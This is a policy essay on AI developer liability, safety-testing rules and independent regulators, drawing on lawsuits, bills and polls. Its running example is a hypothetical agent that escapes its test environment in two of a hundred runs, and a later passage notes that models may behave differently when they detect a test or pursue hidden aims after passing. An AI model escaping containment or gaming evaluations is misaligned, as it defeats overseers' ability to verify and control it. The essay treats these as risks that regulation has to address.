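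It would also have to test for foreseeable misuse and record why it adopted or rejected each precaution. But negligence law could discourage testing, because the pharmacies' strongest evidence is the developer's own test, and a cynical lawyer might advise the next developer not to run it. A court can treat failure to test as carelessness in itself, but only if someone can show what a competent firm would have tested. Mandatory testing would remove the option to skip the test. The EU directive addresses missing evidence by letting courts order a manufacturer to disclose relevant documents and presume a defect if it refuses.

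Liability would lead firms to buy insurance and write contracts that divide responsibility. Developers would want business customers to accept responsibility for their own changes to a model, and those customers would want the developer to cover existing faults. Small companies could find this harder than OpenAI or Google, since they have fewer lawyers and less to offer an insurer.

Some firms would withdraw useful features. The Argument generally favours liability but warns that if companies were liable for all medical advice, they would train their chatbots to refuse to give any, although a chatbot that tells someone to go to the emergency room can save a life. Three-quarters of voters in its poll wanted professional standards for medical advice, but the question doesn't seem to have included the risk of losing that advice.

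### Is a model more like a motor or a blender?

The AI researcher Andrew Ng objects that this kind of liability falls on the wrong party. In a *Time* article against SB 1047, he compared AI to the electric motor, which can power a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. A motor manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will use its product in a bomb. The Argument quotes him as writing, "It makes more sense to regulate a blender, rather than its motor." On this view, safety depends on the application, so the law should deal with whoever builds or misuses the application.

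His point about guarantees is right, and it is a strong reason not to make developers pay for every crime that involves their models. It is a much weaker objection to negligence liability, which requires reasonable care rather than a guarantee. A motor manufacturer already has to pay if a badly designed motor catches fire. In the pharmacy case, the chain complains that the developer knew about a particular weakness and left out an affordable fix.

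The Argument disputes the comparison. A consumer chatbot is a finished product that reflects thousands of decisions by its maker, and companies sell it as a substitute for human judgement. By that account, the developer is selling the blender rather than just the motor. Developers also keep more control over their product than a motor manufacturer, which can't switch off a motor after it has left the factory. Most people use a model through the developer's own website or app, where the developer can refuse a request, notice a suspicious pattern or close an account.

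Ng's comparison works better for models with downloadable weights, the numerical settings that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them can run the model privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Meta, which has released such models, complained that SB 1047 ignored the many companies involved in building an AI system. The Argument accepts that a developer shouldn't always answer for a user who has rebuilt its model. The Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would treat a deployer as the developer if the deployer made a "material and substantial change" to the product, or caused the harm by deliberately misusing it contrary to its express warranty. Even so, a court might decide that releasing the weights was careless if the safeguards can be removed in an afternoon.

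### What the courts are being asked

The leading lawsuits so far concern chatbots and young people. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death, and that the company owed foreseeable users, including minors, reasonable care in designing its product. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, had already sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where her claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The companies agreed to settle her case in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

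State governments have joined in. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the complaint will probably serve as a playbook for other plaintiffs and show legislators what they might prohibit, whether or not Florida wins. (A suit filed in November 2026 seeks to halt frontier development, not to obtain damages.)

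A victory for the Raines would only partly help the pharmacies. Courts readily accept that a company owes some care to its users, and Adam Raine was one. The pharmacies are strangers to the developer, and the harm to them came through a criminal's actions. Courts would still have to decide whether the duty extends that far, how to divide the blame between the developer and the criminal, and whether a model's written answer counts as speech or as part of a product. They would also need experts to explain why a model gave a certain answer, which even its developer often doesn't know.

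Opinions differ on whether judges alone should settle AI firms' liability. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants American courts to hold the companies responsible for harm their chatbots cause. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) favors a written duty of care for chatbot companies and cites claims that Character.AI's products contributed to several teenage suicides. Courts can start now and adapt the rules to the facts, but they can rule only on the cases that reach them, and a settlement sets no precedent.

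### What legislatures have tried

California's SB 1047 was the most prominent American attempt to impose a legal duty on frontier developers. It would have required them to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, to be able to shut their models down and to report safety incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply. Companies objected that nobody had agreed what reasonable care meant for such models. The Argument replies that the bill would have given them a good reason to agree. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

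Later bills have relied more on product law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also stop developers from using their terms of service to escape liability. In the pharmacy case, it would settle whether a model is a product, but the chain would still have to prove a defect and its link to the attack.

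The European Commission planned two directives on liability but went ahead with only one. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Product Liability Directive went ahead, and it removed countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries. Without the AI Liability Directive, companies that are victims, like the pharmacy chain, have to rely on 27 different national laws.

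Other proposals would reduce liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about how the models work. The professionals would remain responsible for checking the tools' answers.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would go further. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Their developers would not be liable for an incident that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did more than $1 billion in property damage, unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly. In return, they would have to publish a safety plan, but Munis (2026) reported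 in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill has no means of enforcing it.

Under the bill, a developer that was careless but not reckless could owe damages for a $900 million accident and nothing for a $1.1 billion one. Insolvency already weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters, and the bill's shield would remove most of the incentive that remains. OpenAI supports the bill, arguing that it reduces serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically doesn't matter when a highly dangerous activity causes harm. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the proposal "pretty indefensible". Experts expected the bill to fail.

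Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and backed a competing bill, SB 3261. According to Munis, that bill would make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. For catastrophes, it would require a public safety plan and a system for reporting incidents.

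## Does the public want safety put before speed, and what would that demand?

Binding rules that put safety before speed are meant to prevent harms such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's booking system, whereas a lawsuit can compensate the hospital only afterwards. Most Americans tell pollsters they would accept slower AI development in return for safety rules, but it is less clear that they see slower development as a sacrifice.

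### Questions that name slower development as the price

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 86% of American adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults in late September 2026 and reported a margin of error of ±3.5 points, about the same precision as a simple random sample of 780. For a survey in May, it had live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers, in English or Spanish. If it used the same method in September, this was a probability sample, and chance can't explain a 77-point lead. But people may give a more responsible-sounding answer to a live interviewer than on a screen. The question also didn't specify who would write the "independent" standards, or whether development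 would slow by a week or by ten years.

Gallup put the trade-off more evenly in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness. Respondents chose between two government priorities, each with a drawback. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

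This is better evidence than a question about a single proposal, and the sponsor had no obvious interest in the result. But the winning option combined AI safety with data security, so it would have attracted people who mainly worry about stolen medical records. The word "maintain" also implies that the government already has such rules, and people often prefer to keep what exists. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind.

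Support was lower when the question included government oversight. In the Bullfinch Group poll that Demand Progress published in 2025, 54% preferred more government oversight even if AI progress slowed, 23% preferred faster progress with less oversight, and 23% were unsure. In the same poll, 76% said companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. That question didn't include a tradeoff, which may explain part of the gap. But some people probably want safe products and doubt that the government is the right body to supervise them.

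Gallup and its partner surveyed 3,152 adults again in June 2026. The summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers trust, training and jobs, but gives no new figure on the choice between rules and speed. Trust in AI was low and had hardly changed, while optimism about its effect on the economy had declined. In 2025, people who trusted AI were more likely to choose speed, so the new results give no reason to expect more people to choose it now.

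### Four attitudes that are easy to confuse

Polls have measured dislike of AI's pace, support for rules and acceptance of delay, but the main polls on safety and speed haven't asked people to accept a personal sacrifice. Someone can dislike the pace without wanting a law about it, or want a law but expect to give up nothing for it. They might also accept a delay to AI in general but object if it meant waiting longer for a cancer treatment.

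The Associated Press and NORC found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it too slow and about a quarter thought the pace about right. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". A Reuters/Ipsos poll a few days earlier found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

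Support for rules is at least as broad. In the spring of 2026, 65% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. When a Fox News poll in May asked which goal regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. Fox News (2026) drew its 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file and reached most of them by phone, so the sample is respectable. The question is less useful because "the public interest" could mean safety, jobs, privacy or lower electricity bills, and many people would say that innovation serves it too.

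When the Associated Press and NORC asked about more specific goals, about eight in ten adults thought that keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers should be extremely or very important to the government. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both goals and on promoting innovation, but differed over competition with other countries and harm to the environment. Respondents could call every goal important, so these figures don't show what people would give up.

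Polls that ask about safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" present a trade-off only to people who want AI to develop quickly. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86% of adults supported safety standards and 77% wanted companies to slow or stop the development of powerful AI, so at least 63% held both views (86 + 77 − 100). At least 73% of the standards' supporters were therefore accepting a slowdown they already wanted.

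The remaining 23% would be a better test of willingness to accept delay. Support for the standards in this group could be as low as 39%, if everyone who wanted to slow or stop AI also supported them, or as high as 100%, if the overlap was smaller. Quinnipiac could show the actual figure by publishing a cross-tabulation of the two questions.

A question about what people would personally give up for safety would have to be specific, such as paying $10 more a month for software or waiting an extra year for a useful diagnostic tool. People might still choose safety, but there is some reason to expect less enthusiasm. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was commissioned by an organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York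 politician known for campaigning on AI safety, which would presumably have liked a higher ranking. Mentioning a risk to the country already seems to reduce support. When Napolitan News Service (2026) mentioned the risk of China taking the lead, 43% thought limited regulation was the bigger danger and 33% thought strict regulation was.

### What a binding safety priority would require

The hypothetical agent that broke out of its test environment in two of a hundred runs shows what a legislature would have to settle.

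Putting safety before speed would begin with a list of dangers. For frontier AI, the list usually includes help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and a model that escapes human control. The list matters because a developer in a hurry is unlikely to spend weeks testing for a danger the law doesn't mention.

Each danger then needs a test. For the agent, testers could build a sealed copy of a company's network and set tasks that are easier to finish by breaking out. Weapons are harder to test for because testers can't let volunteers make real ones. Instead, they measure whether the model helps people with harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills, and experts judge how far the results apply to real weapons.

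Making a decision from the test result requires a threshold. Even a threshold of one escape in a thousand runs would allow about 100 escapes a day if customers gave the agent 100,000 similar tasks a day. Engineers can estimate that figure, but deciding how many escapes are tolerable is a political choice that depends on what the agent could do once it was out.

The developer must also show that the model meets the threshold, and a short test shows very little. Suppose the engineers fix the agent and it completes 100 runs without an escape. An agent that escapes 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record. If the true escape rate is p, the chance of no escapes in n independent runs is:

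(1 − p)ⁿ

The developer needs about 3,000 runs without an escape to have 95% confidence that the escape rate is below one in a thousand, and that result applies only to tasks like those in the test. For other tasks, the developer has to argue that the model is safe enough and give evidence for each step of the argument, which is often called a safety case. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI must be able to make "very confident safety cases" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

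The last requirement is a rule for what happens when a model fails a test. Without one, a company can run every test, publish a bad result and release the model anyway. The law might delay the release until the model passes, allow it only for selected customers, or require the developer to remove a dangerous ability. The rule should also cover models already in use, because testers may discover a new weakness months after the launch.

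### How four sets of rules compare

California has the older of the two state laws on frontier AI. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a very capable model could be exempt if it was trained efficiently. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must post a report before making a new frontier model available to others, and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

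New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The amendments also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use that power to make the requirements more specific.

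In the European Union, a code of practice from July 2025 supplies most of the detail on the AI Act's duties to test models and reduce risks. Companies that sign the code must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and must not release a model that exceeds it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the act another way.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and make a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed.

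| Step | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) | White House agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Similar to California | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking |
| Tests | Developer chooses and describes them | Developer chooses and describes them | Required by law, but the developer designs them | Company monitors its models and an auditor checks the controls |
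| Threshold | Developer sets its own | Developer sets its own | Developer sets its own under the code | None stated |
| Evidence | Public report and summaries to the state | Public report and disclosures to the state | Report to the EU's AI Office | Reports to the company's board |
| If a model falls short | Fine if the developer breaks its own published policy | Fine if the developer breaks its own published policy | Commission can demand fixes, restrict the model or fine the developer | Company is to fix the problem, with no penalty |
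| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None stated |

All four cover the dangers reasonably well but are weak on the threshold for release. A Californian developer could publish a policy that tolerates two escapes in a hundred runs, follow it exactly and release the agent lawfully. Publishing the policy would embarrass the company and might help the hospital's lawyers, but it wouldn't stop the launch. The EU comes closest to making safety a binding priority, because the Commission can reject a developer's judgement and act against the model.

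None of this matches what people told pollsters they wanted. Quinnipiac asked about requiring companies to meet independent standards, but the two state laws require companies to publish standards they wrote themselves, and the White House agreement requires nothing. In Gallup's survey, only 16% wanted each company to create its own rules, although 53% liked the idea of companies agreeing on a shared set. The White House agreement might eventually produce shared rules, since the signatories promised to meet regularly and establish common standards.

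Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the agreement balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the agreement. Jia's doubts seem well founded, because the agreement depends most on a company's goodwill when a delay would be expensive. It is still useful if the auditors are competent, and its text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later.

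### What it would cost

Safety and speed can conflict in the week before a launch. According to Duball, the New York Times saw company emails and reported that OpenAI executives had pressed for faster testing months before the Hugging Face breach, and that the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Over several years he may be right, since customers won't rely on agents they don't trust.

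For most companies, waiting would cost much more than testing. If each run of the escape test costs $50 in computing and staff time, the 3,000 runs would cost $150,000. If the company expects the agent to bring in $200 million a month, a two-month delay would cost up to $400 million in revenue, although some customers would buy later. The rival's head start could cost the company even more.

The maximum penalties in California ($1 million per violation) and New York ($1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones) look small beside those sums. A company that weighed only the fine against the cost of delay would release the agent. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, which is at least comparable to the cost of waiting. The power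 to restrict a model is a stronger incentive, because it can take away the revenue that made an early launch attractive.

Companies would also have to pay for secure places to test dangerous abilities and for specialists in fields such as virology, and leave enough time in the schedule to repair a model and test it again. The revenue threshold in California and New York spares small developers the heaviest duties, but this means a small company could build something dangerous without having to meet them.

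To judge whether a safety test is any good, governments would need machine-learning engineers who can run the models themselves, security specialists, scientists with clearance to discuss weapons, and statisticians who would notice that 100 test runs without a failure prove little. Britain's AI Security Institute, with about 100 technical specialists, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but many of them worked on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act. California's reports go to an agency that mainly handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and New York's go to a department that supervises banks and insurers. Both can hire experts, but AI companies can usually pay them far more.

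### Are the tests good enough?

Critics say governments shouldn't make a product's release depend on tests that nobody fully trusts. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Trump made the argument more crudely, telling reporters that models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine. There is a good deal of truth in this. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. Developers can train a model to pass a known test without making it safer, and two competent teams can get different results from the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities.

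Testing can also cause harm, as it did in the Hugging Face breach. A law that required more tests of hacking ability without rules for containing the models could lead to more such accidents.

The weakness of current tests is more a reason to distrust a pass than to ignore a failure. If the hypothetical agent breaks out twice in a hundred runs, the engineers have learned something important, even if the test is crude. A clean record on the same test should reassure them much less. A legislature could therefore require companies to fix the failures they find, without treating a pass as proof of safety. It could also leave the details to technical standards that officials update every few months. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological advances had already made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, and a threshold written into a statute could become outdated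 just as quickly.

This reply works best for dangers that testers can count, such as escapes from a sealed network. It works less well for the possibility that a model behaves properly under observation and pursues some other aim later, because such a model would also pass the tests. If the law required developers to prove that a model couldn't behave this way, they might be unable to comply, and the safety standard would in effect be a pause.

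## Does the public want an independent regulator, and what would that demand?

Most Americans want an outsider to judge whether a developer's safety evidence is good enough, and most would let the federal government stop a dangerous release. But they also doubt that the federal government would do the job well.

### Support for specific powers

For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, about a month before news broke of the breach at Hugging Face. It found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results. It also found that 80% would give the federal government authority to block the release of a system that posed a risk.

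Respondents could only support or oppose these powers, but another question in the survey allowed "not sure", and government authority got less support on it. Asked who should generally have the final say when officials and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. At least 31% of adults (80 − 49) therefore supported the power to block a release but did not say the government should have the final say. Some of them may want a court to decide. Others probably hadn't considered who decides that a system poses a risk, or how large the risk must be.

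Support for a new agency is about as high. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports that 80% of 2,509 adults surveyed nationally in February favoured a federal body that would watch for problems with new AI programs, define best practices, advise on policy and enforce regulation. Support was 85% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. The researchers then surveyed 19,564 people in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, where support ranged from 75% to 83%. They recruited from opt-in panels, including Cint, so the exact percentages may be off, but chance can't explain majorities that large in every state and district.

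In the autumn, a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). But a bipartisan agency can be ineffective. The Federal Election Commission often deadlocks because no party may hold more than three of its six seats and most decisions need four votes.

### Whom do people trust?

People prefer experts to officials. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked Americans in October 2026 to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these results:

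| Entity | Share naming it among their three |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Independent experts came first, but even with three choices, more than half of respondents left them out.

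Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a spring 2026 survey in which 71% of respondents trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Fathom argues for giving outside experts a larger role, so this result supports its position, but experts also ranked first in Navigator's results.

The 61% for technology companies is harder to explain, because in September 74% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may believe that a company understands its own models without trusting its leaders. "Technology companies" may also make people think of a familiar phone maker rather than an AI laboratory.

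Many Americans doubt that the federal government will regulate AI well. In January, Fox News (2026) found that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI properly, while 36% had at least some. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found in May that two-thirds of adults thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported by Fortune, found that people had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

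Some of this distrust has nothing to do with AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% to 16%, according to AP-NORC (2026). For information about inflation and the cost of living, it fell from 26% to 18%.

Confidence also depends on who is president. In the January Fox News poll, 57% of MAGA supporters were confident that the government could regulate AI, well above the average. But the overall figure had hardly changed since 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so many Democrats and Republicans may have swapped positions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue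 in the survey, but it still suggests that the parties agree much more about whether to regulate AI than about whom to trust to do it.

Two Fox News polls gave different impressions of who voters want in charge of AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in December 2025, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Those results don't include an independent regulator. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) covered a May 2026 poll that asked how much responsibility each group should have, and 54% wanted the industry to have a great deal, 51% the federal government and 39% the states. Wanting the industry to be responsible is compatible with wanting strict regulation, just as a restaurant is responsible for its food even though an inspector can close it.

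The doubts have not reduced demand for regulation. In late winter, 65% of people told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. In early summer, 68% said so, a rise that could be due to chance.

### Why people might empower a government they doubt

If Verasight's adults shared the views of the Fox News voters, at least 43% of them would both support a federal power to block AI systems and doubt the government's ability to regulate AI (80 + 63 − 100). The surveys covered different populations five months apart, so the figure is only illustrative, but it suggests that many people hold both views.

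Perhaps people want a regulator that is independent of both politicians and companies. The Navigator and Fathom results suggest this, as does the nine-point gap in Verasight's survey between support for independent review and support for a federal power to block a release. But the phrase "independent experts" sounds appealing without committing anyone to a specific arrangement. Experts outside government can publish a warning, but they can't order a company to delay a launch unless a law gives them that power, and someone would then have to appoint them.

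Another possibility is that people want a check on the companies and will accept almost anyone who can provide it, even an inspector they may expect to be mediocre. This fits the high support for every proposed power and the comparisons between government and industry, in which government usually wins despite its poor reputation. In June, the AI Policy Institute found that likely voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to judge whether a model was safe in a dispute between the government and Anthropic, 30% chose the government and 14% the company. The December Fox News poll fits less well because the industry narrowly came first, but the other choices were the states and politicians in Washington.

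Or people may not have thought about how an agency would work. In the question about Anthropic, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, and 33% told Verasight that they couldn't judge the motives behind the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves. These people probably don't have firm views on how to appoint a regulator's board.

Most of the support comes from people wanting a check on companies, and much of the confusion over who should provide it comes from unfamiliarity. People plausibly want the regulator to be independent too, but pollsters have hardly tested this. They could describe the same agency to two random halves of a sample, telling one half that the president can dismiss its head at any time and the other that the head serves a fixed term. Much higher support for the fixed-term version would show that people care about independence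 and don't just like the word.

### Washington, the states and other countries

Few Americans want to stop states from regulating AI before Congress acts. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 16% of respondents, and 20% of Republicans, would bar state rules outright. The most popular choice in both parties was to let states act until Congress passes a law, which 54% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans supported.

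Earlier polls also found preemption unpopular, although campaigners against it paid for them. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) found that 59% of voters opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules in May 2025. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. In the same survey, 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That wording probably explains much of the 22-point difference, so 59% is the better guide. When Congress considered attaching preemption to a defence bill later that year, Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* found majorities against it in every age and income group, with adults under 35 opposed by 61% to 22%.

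People can oppose preemption and still want the federal government to lead on AI. Annenberg found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and only 15% wanted the states to. Common Sense Media found that 73% wanted both to regulate. Many people seem to want national rules but want to keep state rules until those are in place.

For voters who would let states regulate until Congress acts, the quality of the federal law matters. A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a ceiling stops them from going further. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, complained that the Obernolte–Trahan bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". These voters might accept a ceiling with a strong regulator behind it but feel cheated by one that froze state laws in return for two audits a year, though pollsters haven't asked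 them to choose between the two.

Support for international authority depends heavily on the alternative offered. The Program for Public Consultation found that 77% favoured an international treaty on large-scale AI, including 78% of Republicans. But when Fox News asked in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently, voters split 51% to 49%, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. Fathom found a similar split, 49% to 41%, between international coordination on artificial general intelligence and full American control. Support dropped further when the question made clear that coordination meant giving up some control.

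### What an empowered regulator needs

Suppose that before launch, a developer submits to a regulator the hypothetical agent that broke out of its test environment in two of a hundred runs.

An independent regulator first needs a law that defines which models and dangers it covers and what it may order. Without that law, developers can refuse to comply. The law must also protect the regulator's officials from political pressure, which is difficult in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal at will. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a law that allowed removal only for cause. An American AI agency might therefore be less independent than Congress intended.

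Officials also need access to the model and the company's records. The company might report two escapes in a summary without mentioning that both happened on the hardest tasks, or that its engineers had stopped the other runs early. Officials would want the full logs, emails about the launch date, and a chance to run the agent themselves, ideally without its usual safeguards. Keeping a copy of the model would make the regulator a target for thieves, so it may be safer to test on the developer's computers under the regulator's control.

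The regulator needs technical staff to interpret all this, and money to pay them. If the money comes from an annual budget, politicians can punish an unpopular decision by cutting it. A levy on developers avoids that problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, charges the companies it supervises for most of its costs. But if companies can bargain over the levy, they gain influence over the regulator. A legislature can reduce that influence by fixing the rate in law.

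The regulator should have powers between approving a model and banning it, because with only those two options it would probably hesitate to ban a model over two escapes. It could more easily order 3,000 further runs, restrict the agent to a few customers, or delay the launch until the engineers finish the fix. Fines are useful against a company that hides results, but they come too late to contain a dangerous agent.

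Finally, the developer needs a way to appeal. If a two-month delay costs up to $400 million in revenue, a court hearing a year later won't help much, so the law should provide a fast tribunal with technical advisers. The law also has to settle whether the developer can launch the agent during an appeal, since allowing that would largely defeat the power to block a launch.

### Four kinds of oversight in 2026

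The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies' duties had already applied for a year, but the Commission could not enforce them until then (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

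An amendment that took effect in July also made the office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). That would cover the hypothetical agent. But developers don't need the office's approval before release, so even the EU doesn't guarantee the independent review that 89% of Americans told Verasight they wanted.

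The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and described it as industry's main point of contact for testing. It can evaluate models that companies agree to share, but it can't make them share one, stop a release or fine anyone. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, about two-thirds of Democrats and of Republicans supported authorising the federal AI testing office in law.

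Britain's AI Security Institute is better established but has the same legal weakness. Its influence comes from its expertise and from the embarrassment a critical report can cause, which a company in a hurry might decide to accept.

The evaluators who work inside the companies come closest to the independent experts that people prefer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, much the same access as an employee. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

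| What a regulator needs | EU AI Office | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | UK AI Security Institute | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | EU law | None to regulate companies | None to regulate companies | Agreement with the company |
| Access | Can demand documents and models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Often deep, within agreed limits |
| Technical staff | A few dozen on advanced models | Small team in a standards agency | More than 100 | Six at Anthropic, several organisations at OpenAI |
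| Funding | EU budget | Federal budget | Government budget | Donations, investors or fees, depending on the organisation |
| Power to block or fine | Both, after a legal process | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Appeal | EU courts | No binding decisions to appeal | No binding decisions to appeal | Private negotiation over redactions |
| Protection from capture | Staff ethics rules and outside scientific advisers | Federal ethics rules | Civil service rules | Right to publish, but the company controls access |

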